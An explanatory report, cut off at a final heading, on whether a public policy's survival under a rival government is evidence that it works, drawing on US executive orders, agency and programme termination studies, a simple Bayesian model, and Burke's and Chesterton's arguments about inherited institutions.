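# What a policy's survival under rival governments shows about whether it works

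## What it means for a policy to survive a change of government

Policy persistence is the continuation of a public policy after the government that adopted it has left office. Tax rules, benefit programmes, safety standards and administrative procedures often remain in force under a rival government, meaning a successor from a competing party or coalition. Political scientists study persistence to learn why governments keep what they inherit. Defenders of a policy also cite its persistence as evidence that it works, because a rival government had the chance to remove it and kept it. The same reasoning could apply to AI safety requirements such as compute reporting, which obliges AI developers to tell a government about very large training runs. The United States adopted compute reporting in 2023 and revoked it in 2025.

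The case made for Executive Order 12866 is a clear example of the argument. The order, which US President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to weigh costs against benefits and to send significant draft regulations to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), for review. *The Bright Future of Executive Order 12866* (2018), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, noted that the order had lasted 25 years under two Democratic and two Republican presidents, and concluded that its core principles "have proved their value over time".

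A policy's survival under a rival government can suggest that it works. The new government has a motive to discard its predecessor's policies and can question the officials who ran them, so if it keeps one, it may have looked at the results and liked them. The inference holds only if the government did look at the results and kept the policy because of them. It also depends on what "kept" and "works" mean, since each word can mean several things.

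### Forms of survival

A policy survives formally if its legal text stays in force, whether or not anyone funds, enforces or uses it. It survives in the budget if it is still funded, and in enforcement if officials still inspect, process and penalise. It can also survive under a new name, when a successor government repeals the old text and puts much the same substance into a new one.

Suppose a government passes an act that requires landlords to test their flats for lead paint every five years, and pays for 40 inspectors. A rival party wins the next election. Its government leaves the act in place but cuts the inspectors to three, and landlords soon learn that nobody will check. Later a third government repeals the act, moves the same five-yearly test into a general housing code and hires 50 inspectors. Someone tracking the legal text would record that the policy survived the second government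 and ended under the third, while someone counting inspections would record that it lapsed under the second and resumed under the third.

In Executive Order 12866, Clinton gave OIRA 90 days for most reviews, with a possible 30-day extension, and required it to disclose the changes it asked for. The Center for Progressive Reform's *20 Years of 12866* (2013) described those parts of the order as "all but dead" because OIRA overran its deadlines, reviewed drafts informally before any public record began, and let rules die without a written explanation. This is a critic's account with few figures, but it concerns specific duties in the order. It is also compatible with the praise the order received five years later, which was for its principles and its continued central role in rulemaking.

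The Clinton order also continued an earlier policy under a new name. It replaced an order that President Ronald Reagan had issued in 1981, and Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a report for the US Congress, notes that it kept many of the basic features while arguably easing the cost-benefit requirements. A Democrat therefore ended a Republican's order after twelve years, but White House review of regulations on cost-benefit lines has continued for some 45 years. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* adds that the current administration has formally endorsed the Clinton order. In February 2025, President Donald Trump amended its definition of an "agency" (Federal Register, 2025) but left the rest of the framework in place.

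Researchers don't agree on how much a policy can change and still count as the same one. In *Continuity and Change in Social Policy*, Béland and Powell (2016) found no generally accepted way to measure policy change, which makes the findings of different studies hard to compare. They do review a useful distinction, drawn by the political scientist Peter Hall, between a policy's goals, its instruments and the settings of those instruments. Testing flats for lead every six years instead of every five changes a setting, while giving up the aim of protecting children from lead changes the goal and leaves little of the policy, even if the act keeps its title.

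Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, two scholars of institutions, distinguished five gradual kinds of change:

- **Displacement:** new rules replace the old ones.
- **Layering:** a government attaches new rules to the old ones and so alters how they work.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same while outside conditions change their effect. If the fine for an untested flat stays at 500 dollars while rents triple, the act weakens without anyone amending it.
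- **Conversion:** officials apply unchanged rules to a new purpose, for instance by using the lead inspections mainly to look for unlicensed tenants.
- **Exhaustion:** an institution gradually withers away.

Drift and conversion matter most when inferring from a policy's survival whether it works, because neither shows up in a list of laws in force. Jacob Hacker, whose work Béland and Powell summarise, judged drift the most pervasive of the hidden forms of cutback in American social policy in the 1980s and 1990s. Many programmes stayed in place while the protection they gave people eroded.

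### What it means for a policy to work

A policy is effective if it causes the outcome its makers intended, judged against what would have happened without it. Suppose lead poisoning among children in rented flats falls from 50 cases per 10,000 to 30 in the years after the act. If it would have fallen to 32 anyway, because manufacturers had stopped selling lead paint, the act prevented 2 cases per 10,000, not 20. Evaluators can't observe the figure of 32 directly, so they have to estimate it, usually from similar places or people that the policy did not reach.

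A government can have several good reasons to keep a policy that has no effect on its intended outcome. Voters may like the policy, though they may also resent one that works. It may be valuable to the politicians in office because it gives them control over agencies or something to announce. It may also be easy to run, with settled forms and few complaints.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Executive Order 12866* (2018) reports on an anniversary event where officials discussed why the order had lasted. Sally Katzen, who headed OIRA under Clinton, said that it had largely continued the analytical requirements of earlier presidents and that early consultation had won it support, especially among political appointees in the agencies. Neomi Rao, who headed OIRA under Trump, observed that an administration can apply the framework whatever its policy goals. These are believable explanations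 of survival, but they concern acceptance and usefulness to presidents rather than the order's effects. Clark Nardinelli, chief economist of the Food and Drug Administration, came closer to a claim about effects when he credited the order's principles with a marked improvement in agencies' analysis. But better analysis is only a step toward the order's purpose, which was regulation whose benefits justify its costs, and the report gives no estimate of what agencies would have produced without the order.

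### Why a rival government might keep a policy

There are five possible explanations for a policy's survival. The first is inattention, where nobody with the power to end the policy ever considers doing so. The second is that the time, money, legal risk and political capital needed for repeal may outweigh anything the new government would gain. The third is agency routine, where the policy continues because officials have built it into their forms, software and training. The fourth is path dependence, where earlier choices make later departures harder or less likely, as when firms and households have arranged their affairs around a rule. The fifth is learning from results, where the new government examines what the policy has achieved and keeps it for that reason.

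A policy's survival is evidence that it works only if governments keep it because they have learned from its results. A policy can also survive, whether or not it works, because governments overlook it or find it too hard to repeal. This inertia has an advantage from the start, since a policy stays in force unless someone ends it. In 2008 a counsellor to President George W. Bush, quoted by Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, described an order on budget earmarks as one that future presidents "have to repeal or live with". A president can live with an order without making any decision, but has to decide to repeal it. DeLeon's *A theory of termination in the policy process* (1977) attributes the scarcity of research on ending policies to how emotionally unpalatable and politically difficult it is to end them.

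More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The lead-paint act might prevent hundreds of poisonings a year and still have survived because the housing minister has never heard of it. Its defenders would then be right that it works, but wrong to cite its survival as proof.

Governments can also remove a policy for reasons unrelated to its results. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that nobody could make them join a union. Clinton revoked the order ten months later, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009, each within weeks of taking office. The evidence about how the notices affected workplaces is very unlikely to have reversed each time as well. Richards's report shows that Trump's first administration left Obama's order in place, but this alone does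 not show whether anyone in that White House had considered it.

### The hazard rate

Whether eight years is a long time for a policy to last depends on how long such policies usually last. Researchers who study survival describe this with the hazard rate, which is the chance that a policy ends in a given period, given that it has lasted until then. Suppose 200 policies are in force when a new government arrives. If 40 end in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent. If 16 of the remaining 160 end in the second year, the rate for that year is 16 out of 160, or 10 per cent. The chance of lasting through both years is the chance of lasting through the first multiplied by the chance of then lasting through the second. That is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which matches the 144 of the original 200 policies that remain.

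If a policy has a steady 10 per cent chance of ending each year, it has a 43 per cent chance of lasting eight years (0.9⁸). Surviving two presidential terms would then be unremarkable, even if governments chose which policies to end at random.

The hazard rate for a group of policies can fall over time even if no single policy becomes safer with age, because the fragile ones tend to end first. Suppose that 100 of the 200 policies are fragile, with a 40 per cent chance of ending each year, and the other 100 are sturdy, with a 5 per cent chance. In the first year 45 end, a hazard rate of 22.5 per cent for the whole group. The rate falls to about 18.5 per cent in the second year and about 15 per cent in the third, because fewer fragile policies remain each time. The sturdy policies are not necessarily effective, since they might simply have a legal form that is harder to undo.

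### Who can undo what in the United States

American policies come in four main legal forms, and the same hostile successor faces a very different task with each.

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over the president's veto. Unless a court strikes it down, only a later statute can repeal it, so a new president who dislikes one needs Congress to act. Congress sometimes protects a policy that began in a weaker form by writing it into a statute. It did this with a series of presidential sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to end them must now follow the procedure in the statute.

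An agency regulation is a rule with the force of law that an agency makes under powers from Congress. The agency can rescind it, but generally only by the process that created it. According to *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025), the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments (usually for 30 to 90 days), answers the significant ones, and publishes a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, reviews significant rules twice during this process. Opponents can then sue. According to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), the agency must give good reasons for the change, address any earlier factual findings that contradict it, and consider people who have relied on the old rule. Congress can also overturn a regulation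 by passing a law, in some cases through a fast-track procedure, or deny the agency money to carry it out.

The second Trump administration has tried to make regulations quicker to repeal. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House (2025) told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without public comment, relying on an exception for "good cause". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* reports that a later memorandum encouraged agencies to justify repeals by legal argument rather than by analysis of a regulation's impact. Such a repeal involves no finding about whether the regulation worked.

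Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, found that few agencies had used the theory so far, but that postponing a regulation had proved easier. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency delayed compliance with a 2024 emissions rule for steel plants, immediately and without prior comment. It took comments afterwards and issued a final version of the delay in December. In July 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to the July 2025 delay as moot. Throughout those months the 2024 rule formally survived, but nobody had to meet the requirements the agency had postponed.

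An executive order is a directive from the president, based on the president's constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has delegated. It stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but any later president can revoke it immediately with a new order, without consulting Congress, unless Congress has written its terms into a statute. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on delegated powers, but it rarely does. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 per cent of executive orders. Compute reporting began in an executive order, which a new president revoked on his first day.

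Agency guidance explains how an agency reads the law or intends to use its discretion. It is generally not binding, though companies may feel pressure to follow it. The agency that issued it can usually withdraw it without public comment, so it is quicker to undo than a regulation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains. Congress can also overturn guidance.

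Many policies combine several of these forms, and the parts can end at different times. Obama revoked a 2007 Bush order on the review of guidance but left in force the White House bulletin that accompanied it. Trump issued an order with similar requirements in 2019, and some agencies wrote those requirements into their own regulations. Joe Biden revoked Trump's order on his first day in office. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Energy still went through notice and comment to remove its rule implementing the order.

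## How often policies outlast the governments that made them

Political scientists have counted how often American agencies, programmes, laws and presidential orders end. Their answers range from almost never to more often than not, mainly because they counted different things and defined an ending differently. Where the counts allow a comparison, most policies outlast the next government, even one from the other party.

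### Agencies

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the agencies that existed in 1923, 27 had disappeared by 1973, or about 15 per cent. Those 27 are only 6 per cent of the 421 agencies on the two lists combined, but more than half of the 421 appear only on the 1973 list and so could not have disappeared by then. The comparison leaves out agencies created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

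Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided both problems by following agencies from their creation. Lewis found that 251 of the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and taken from the US government's official manual had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's own text gives 62 per cent.

The two studies' results differ partly because they covered different agencies. Kaufman looked only at executive departments and so left out independent agencies, which may be more fragile. Agencies created since 1946 may also be less durable than older ones, because Congress created more of the older ones by statute. In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

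Lewis also defined termination broadly. He counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if many of its staff carried on with the same work, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. Lewis acknowledges that governments rarely give up a function altogether. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. The death rate of agencies therefore overstates the death rate of policies.

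Lewis's data cover 426 agencies and 6,550 agency-years, with 251 endings, so the average hazard rate is 3.8 per cent a year. At that rate, an agency has a 73 per cent chance of lasting eight years. For the agencies that Kaufman found in 1923, the average rate was about 0.3 per cent a year, which gives a 97 per cent chance of lasting that long.

Lewis then estimated how a change of party affects the risk, using a model in which each condition multiplies the hazard rate by some factor. The rate was about 67 per cent higher for agencies under a president from a different party than the president in office when they were created. It roughly doubled under unified government, when one party holds both the White House and Congress. If one party had full control when the agency was created and the other had full control later, the two effects combined raised the rate by 236 per cent.

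An agency's risk of being abolished is 67 per cent higher under an unfriendly president, but still fairly small. Agencies spent about 46 per cent of their years under an unfriendly president, so the average risk of 3.8 per cent a year implies, very roughly, 3 per cent under a friendly president and 5 per cent under an unfriendly one. On those figures, about 82 agencies in 100 would survive a rival's four-year term, compared with 89 in 100 under a friendly president.

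The agencies that ended had not necessarily failed. Early in the Eisenhower administration, the agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had angered members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices. Those forecasts could have hurt the bureau even if they were accurate. The parties could also agree about an agency's performance but disagree about its future. In the early 1950s both parties concluded that outsiders had too much influence over loans from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, but Democrats mainly wanted to reorganise it, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

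### Programmes and laws

An agency can outlive the programmes it runs, and a programme can move from one agency to another. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied how long federal programmes themselves last. They linked a programme's survival to the party coalitions in power when Congress enacted it and afterwards.

The political scientists Ragusa and Birkhead listed major congressional repeals from 1877 to 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes how the repeals came in bursts. They were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently spent a long time in the minority. When Republicans took control of both chambers in 1995 after many years as the weaker party, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208 per cent, according to the model. Greater unity made no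 difference for a majority that had already held both chambers for a decade.

A change of party is therefore a harder test for some laws than for others. A united party returning after ten years out of power is more likely to repeal a law than a divided majority is. Congress also tended to repeal wartime laws soon after the war ended, but those repeals are little evidence that the laws had failed.

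### Executive orders

A president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress, so revocations show fairly directly what successors choose to keep. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined revocations from 1937 to 2013 and found that how long an order lasted depended on both its fixed characteristics and the later political climate. Thrower proposed that a president who faces a Congress of the other party has to compromise, and so signs more moderate orders that give successors less to object to.

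*Executive Action that Lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) corrects and extends Thrower's data to cover nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and 18 January 2021. Presidents never revoked about 74 per cent of these orders, excluding ceremonial ones such as those that create medals or close offices for a holiday. The average chance of revocation during the next full presidential term was 11 per cent. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the successor came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher when the order had been issued under unified government.

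Even if the 4.5 points come on top of the full 11, an order has about an 85 per cent chance of surviving a rival president's term. The counts from individual handovers look similar. Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each signed hundreds of orders. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017.

Some orders that presidents never revoked still changed a good deal. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, reports that presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 per cent, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some overlap. Most amendments were modest, and fewer than 1 per cent essentially rewrote the order. It also finds that presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or cohesive Congress, or high public disapproval.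 An order may therefore survive because the successor is politically weak.

### Trouble with the data and the models

Lowande and Poznansky found several errors in Thrower's data. Thrower had recorded revocations by year, which makes it unclear who revoked an order in a year when the presidency changed hands. She had attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president and recorded 212 orders as signed before an election when they were signed after it. Another 20 revocations were missing, probably because officials had revised the public tables since Thrower used them. Thrower's original models still gave broadly similar results after the errors were corrected.

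More seriously, the results depended heavily on the model's setup. Thrower had used a survival model, which estimates how various conditions raise or lower the hazard rate over an order's whole life. When Lowande and Poznansky added or removed control variables, the estimated effect of party control could change from positive to negative, or become too uncertain to show a direction. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent across these versions.

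They suspect that one cause is these models' assumption that each revocation is a separate event. In practice a president can revoke many orders at once. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 with a single signature, about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House described those orders as "obsolete or inactive". Most were still in force on paper but no longer served their purpose, and revoking them did not reverse policy on a comparable scale.

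Lowande and Poznansky therefore used a simpler measure, whether a president revoked each order during the next full presidential term. This removes much of the old, inactive material, but it covers only about the first one to seven years in which an order could be revoked. Lewis's estimates for agencies come from the same family of models as Thrower's and could have a similar weakness, since one reorganisation can end several agencies. They are somewhat more reassuring because Lewis got similar results after replacing party labels with measures of ideology.

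### Outcomes that are hard to undo

Successors can leave an order alone because revoking it would no longer achieve much. Lowande and Poznansky call this outcome immutability, meaning that what the order brought about is impractical or very costly to reverse. They counted an order as immutable if it did any of three things:

- released assets or people that the government could not easily get back, for example by selling land or publishing secrets
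- physically moved or altered property
- assigned property or staff to a specific purpose, such as setting aside public land for target practice.

By this standard, about 41 per cent of orders were immutable. Presidents eventually revoked 21 per cent of the immutable orders and 30 per cent of the others. In a model that allows for political conditions, immutable orders were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next presidential term. A change of party had no clear effect on the revocation of immutable orders, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that its effect differed between the two groups.

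A policy's effects can outlast the order that produced them, as happened with the surplus military equipment that the federal government passes to local police. In 2015 Obama ordered police to return tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets, and the agencies that held them complied within six months. The Defense Department had little use for much of the returned equipment and in most instances scrapped it. In Michigan the National Guard blew up the old armoured vehicles in target practice. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but the amount of equipment in circulation did not generally rise. A list of orders would show Obama's policy as ending in 2017, although much of its effect remained.

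The detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, opened under George W. Bush, stayed open throughout Barack Obama's presidency even though he tried to close it. When he took office in 2009, it held about 240 detainees, and he ordered it closed within a year. But the Bush administration had gathered little evidence fit for a criminal trial, and coercive interrogation had tainted some of what it had. Other countries were reluctant to take the detainees, and Congress restricted the use of federal money to move them. Obama called the decision to open the camp the source of the problem.

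The statistical evidence for immutability is weaker than the evidence from these cases. Lowande and Poznansky assumed that officials had carried the orders out, and did not observe outcomes. They classified 63 per cent of the orders automatically from phrases in the titles and read the rest themselves. Two coders working separately agreed on about 89 per cent of a sample, so the classification is fairly consistent. But it is also very broad, and includes both pay rises for officials and the creation of boards to look into particular labour disputes. Presidents have little reason to revoke an order once it has served its purpose. Some of the nine-point gap in revocation rates may therefore exist because orders had served their purpose, not because their effects were hard to reverse.

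Immutable orders have also become less common. They were a majority until the early 1950s, but only about one in five since Reagan. More recent orders tend to set up procedures or impose continuing duties, which a successor can stop. Compute reporting was one such duty. An average over all orders since 1937 probably makes these policies look more durable than they are.

### Policies that change with every change of party

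Averages also hide a small group of policies that presidents reverse again and again. Laine (2026), in *Left, Right, Left*, studied 8,304 executive orders and presidential memoranda from 1945 to 2025 and found that, since 1995, presidents have increasingly aimed their reversals at issues of values and identity rather than at practical problem-solving. The strongest predictors of whether a president would reverse a policy were its age, its history of reversals and the visibility of the directive behind it. Laine's surveys suggest that partisans resent a loss on such issues more than they welcome an equal victory, so repeated reversals lower trust in the federal government overall.

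The Mexico City policy is the standard example of a policy that changes with the party in power. Reagan announced it in 1984 at a conference in that city. In its original form, it denied US family planning money to foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion as a method of family planning, even with money from elsewhere. It has changed at all six handovers between the parties since then. Clinton rescinded it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, Obama rescinded it in 2009, Trump restored and expanded it in 2017, Biden rescinded it in 2021, and Trump restored it again in January 2025. KFF, a health research organisation, calculates in *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, since updated) that the policy has been in effect for 23 of the past 42 years.

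Unusually, researchers have studied this policy's effects. A KFF review of work published between 2001 and 2024 found studies that associated the policy with higher abortion rates, lower use of contraception and gaps in health services. This evidence suggests that the policy works against the aim of reducing abortions, but it can still keep American money away from organisations that provide or promote abortion, whatever happens to the abortion rate. The two parties disagree about which outcome matters, and they kept reversing each other's decisions on the policy despite two decades of research.

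Presidents have mostly made and unmade the policy through memoranda, so counts limited to executive orders largely miss one of the most frequently reversed US policies. In January 2026 the administration put a much wider version into formal rules, covering most non-military foreign aid and adding restrictions on diversity programmes and on what it calls gender ideology. KFF estimates that almost $40 billion could be subject to the new conditions, compared with $7.3 billion under the first Trump administration. A future president who wants to end the policy will now have to deal with those rules as well.

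### What the counts leave out

None of the large counts of agencies, laws and orders measures whether each policy achieved its aim. Researchers recorded when a policy began and ended, which parties held power, what legal form it took and, in some cases, how long the text was or whether newspapers mentioned it. The survival rate would be 85 per cent whether presidents revoked the 15 least effective orders in every 100 or 15 chosen at random.

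Counts of how often policies outlast the governments that made them don't show whether anyone in the new government reviewed a policy before leaving it in place, and most of these counts leave out enforcement.

Lowande and Poznansky's data stop two days before Biden took office, so they exclude his revocations and those Trump made after returning in 2025, including the revocation of compute reporting. Laine's data run to 2025 but, like the other datasets, cover only the United States.

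Adding a measure of effectiveness to these datasets would be hard, because it would mean estimating the results of thousands of policies with very different aims. Researchers have instead looked for indirect evidence. For example, they have checked whether the hazard rate changes as policies age in the way it would if governments were learning, and they have compared referendum proposals that narrowly passed with others that narrowly failed.

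## How much survival can reveal

The more policies survive a change of government, the less one policy's survival tells us about whether it works. If governments keep almost everything they inherit, they are probably keeping many policies that don't work. A simple model of the new government's decision shows how much this weakens survival as evidence that a policy works. The model was made for this report as an illustration, and its probabilities are invented.

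### A model of the successor's decision

A new government removes an inherited policy only if it reconsiders the policy and then decides that repeal is worth the trouble. Let *a* be the probability that it reconsiders. Let *v* be the policy's value to the new government, which is negative if the government would be better off without it. Let *c* be the repeal cost. A government that has reconsidered the policy repeals it if *v* is below −*c*, which means that keeping the policy would hurt the government more than removing it. The chance of survival is then:

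P(survival) = 1 − *a* × P(*v* < −*c*)

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the new housing minister looks at the lead-paint act, and a 70 per cent chance that a minister who looks at it decides to repeal it. The chance of repeal is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent, so the act has an 86 per cent chance of surviving.

In this model *v* is value to the successor, which may have little to do with effectiveness. For example, an act that prevents hundreds of poisonings can have a negative value for a party that landlords finance, and ministers who like to announce inspections can place a positive value on an act that prevents none. *Whose Success Counts* (2026) surveyed 121 experienced practitioners about how often they consider thirty criteria of success, and found clear differences between roles. People who design policies concentrated on programme design and on achieving goals, while those who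 give policies political approval balanced such criteria against others. The second group usually decides whether to repeal a policy.

Effectiveness probably still has some influence on *v*. Suppose P(*v* < −*c*) is 0.3 for effective policies and 0.7 for ineffective ones. If the government reconsiders only one policy in five (*a* = 0.2), 94 per cent of effective policies and 86 per cent of ineffective ones survive. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable survival is if a policy works as if it does not, is 0.94 / 0.86, or about 1.09. For someone who starts with even odds that a policy works, learning that it survived multiplies those odds by 1.09, which raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent.

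If the government reconsiders every policy (*a* = 1), 70 per cent of effective policies survive but only 30 per cent of ineffective ones do. The likelihood ratio is now about 2.33, and survival raises the probability that a policy is effective from 50 to 70 per cent. The two governments are equally good at judging policies and differ only in how many they reconsider.

Difficulty in repealing policies can weaken the evidence just as much as inattention. Suppose a government reconsiders every policy, but repeal is so difficult that it removes only 6 per cent of effective policies and 14 per cent of ineffective ones. The survival rates are again 94 and 86 per cent, and the likelihood ratio is again 1.09. Nobody could tell from the survival rates alone whether crowded agendas had prevented reconsideration or slow legal procedures had made repeal difficult.

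The model also assumes that a government is equally likely to reconsider effective and ineffective policies, but it may reconsider either kind more often. Failures can attract complaints. If the government reconsiders 40 per cent of ineffective policies but only 10 per cent of effective ones, survival raises the probability that a policy works from 50 to 57 per cent. But policies can also attract complaints because they work. Landlords have more reason to lobby against the lead-paint act if inspectors catch them than if inspectors never come. If the government reconsiders 40 per cent of effective policies and 10 per cent of ineffective ones, survival lowers the probability slightly, to 49 per cent.

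### The limit that a high survival rate sets

The probabilities in the model are guesses, but a high survival rate limits the strength of the evidence whatever they are. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(effective | survived) = P(survived | effective) × P(effective) / P(survived)

The chance that an effective policy survives cannot be more than 1, so:

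P(effective | survived) ≤ P(effective) / P(survived)

On average, presidents revoke 11 per cent of executive orders in the next full term. If half of all orders are effective, a surviving order has at most about a 56 per cent chance of being effective. Of 100 orders, 50 would work, and even if all 11 revoked orders were ones that don't, 39 of those would remain alongside the 50 that do, and 50 out of 89 is about 56 per cent. The chance is lower if the president revokes any effective orders. Roughly 85 per cent of orders survive a president from the opposing party, which raises the limit to about 59 per cent.

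Survival could be much better evidence if only 60 per cent of policies survived. With half of policies effective, the share of surviving policies that work could then rise to at most 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83 per cent. This would happen if the government removed 40 policies in 100, all of them ineffective, leaving 50 that work and 10 that don't. But if it chose the 40 at random, about 30 effective and 30 ineffective policies would remain, and survival would reveal nothing about whether a policy works.

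These figures are for a single handover. A policy that has lasted through many handovers has had more chances to be dropped, so its age might be better evidence that it works than its survival under any one government.

### Burke and Chesterton on inherited institutions

The classic case for trusting old institutions comes from the British politician Edmund Burke. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he urged "infinite caution" before pulling down an institution that has served society tolerably well for ages. He had given a reason in his *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament*, which he wrote in 1782 but never delivered. He argued that a nation's long existence and flourishing under a settled scheme of government creates a presumption in favour of that scheme over any untried project. He thought that individuals and crowds can be foolish,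 but that "the species is wise" when it has time.

The model supports Burke if each generation makes its own decision. Suppose five governments in turn reconsider a policy, each judging independently, with the same probabilities of repeal as before. The likelihood ratio for surviving all five is 2.33 to the fifth power, or about 69, which raises the probability that the policy works from 50 to 99 per cent. If each government has only a 20 per cent chance of reconsidering the policy, the ratio is about 1.56 and the probability rises to 61 per cent, even though the policy has lasted just as long.

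*Limits of Reason*, a 2007 article by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, examines Burke's argument using the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. According to the theorem, if each member of a group is more likely than not to choose correctly between two options, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time and judges independently, a majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. *Limits of Reason* points out that a line of court precedents has far fewer "voters" than a broad social tradition, since only 110 justices had ever sat on the US Supreme Court. A policy's record under successive governments has even fewer. If five governments each have a 20 per cent chance of reconsidering the policy, the record contains an average of one vote in total.

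The theorem also requires everyone to answer the same question. If one government kept the lead-paint act for its health benefits and the next kept it for the fees it brings in, their decisions would not be a joint verdict on whether the act protects children.

Sunstein (2008) raises further doubts in *Due Process Traditionalism*, an article on the use of tradition in American constitutional law. People who took part in a tradition may never have accepted any relevant claim about it, just as a government may keep a policy without reconsidering it. They may share a systematic bias, as successive governments would if they all valued a policy for the control it gave them. They may also have joined a cascade, in which each person follows those who came before. Vermeule (2009), in *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory*, adds the problem of epistemic free-riding, where members of a group rely on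 others to find things out. A fifth government might keep a policy because it assumes that one of the first four checked it. Its decision then adds almost nothing to theirs, and multiplying the likelihood ratios overstates the evidence.

Even when every government judges for itself, their judgements may not deserve equal weight. *Limits of Reason* cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's objection that later decision-makers know more than earlier ones because they have seen how things turned out. A recent decision to keep a policy, made with knowledge of its results, could therefore be better evidence than a century of survival.

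Sunstein distinguishes Burke's argument, which relies on how many people have accepted a practice, from the economist Friedrich Hayek's evolutionary argument that long-lasting traditions probably serve useful functions. Hayek's argument requires some process that removes bad traditions, and revocation at a rate of 11 per cent a term is a weak one. Ferejohn (2010) calls Hayek's selection arguments "contextually fragile and contested".

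Burke's own example illustrates the trouble. In 1782 he spoke against an inquiry into how the House of Commons represented the country. Thinly populated old boroughs elected two members each while populous newer cities elected none, and people openly bought and sold seats. The distribution of seats had changed little in centuries, and the Commons debated and rejected the inquiry. But its members owed their seats to the existing system, so its value to them might have been quite different from its value to the country. Parliament reformed the distribution in 1832. Burke himself conceded that the constitution's age was not a sufficient answer to people who thought it bad, and told them to "look to its effects".

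In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what the fence is for. Chesterton argued that someone must have had a reason for building it, though he accepted that the reason might turn out to be bad or out of date.

This is sensible advice about repeal, but it doesn't support inferring from a policy's survival that the policy works. The evidence that the fence has a purpose is that somebody built it, and that evidence is as good the day after construction as a hundred years later. The more governments follow the advice, the less a policy's survival shows about whether it works, because having to investigate each policy before removing it makes repeal harder and leaves more ineffective policies in force.

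### Endurance as a part of success

Some researchers count endurance as part of a policy's success. In *Designing for Policy Success* (2019), Compton, Luetjens and 't Hart score policies from 0 to 1 on each of four dimensions: results, the process that produced the policy, political support and endurance. They take a policy's lowest score as its overall score, so a long life cannot make up for poor results.

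Endurance here also means more than formal survival. A policy gets the top score only if policymakers can adapt its goals or instruments to changing circumstances, and the definition of success requires its performance to last. Lasting performance matters because a programme that cuts poisonings for two years and then collapses has achieved less than one that keeps them down for twenty. But someone has to measure the poisonings to know that the performance has lasted, and after that the policy's survival adds little evidence that it works.

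The study can't show whether enduring policies are usually effective, because it includes only cases that experts had already identified as successes, which excludes long-lived failures. Compton and colleagues chose the cases this way deliberately, to identify routes to success rather than to estimate how often enduring policies get results. Even among these successes, they found policies that did well in some respects but not others. Tony Blair's drive to cut waiting times in Britain's National Health Service was popular, but its effects were relatively short-lived. New Zealand's Whānau Ora programme, which organises social services around the extended Māori family, achieved a good deal without gaining deep or stable support.

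They also warn that a reputation for success can reinforce itself, because a policy looks better the more often people call it a success. People have had more time to praise an older policy, so an evaluator who treats its reputation as separate evidence of its results may be counting its age twice.

How much a policy's survival reveals depends on which governments came next. Finland's comprehensive schools are one of Compton and colleagues' highest-scoring cases, with full marks for both results and endurance. In sixty years, nobody had launched an initiative to change their basic principles. But Finland usually has coalition governments, which almost always include some parties from the previous one, and Compton and colleagues say this is partly why the schools lasted. The schools seldom faced a complete change of government. The evidence that they work comes from other sources, such as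 pupils' performance in international tests.

### When an opponent keeps a policy

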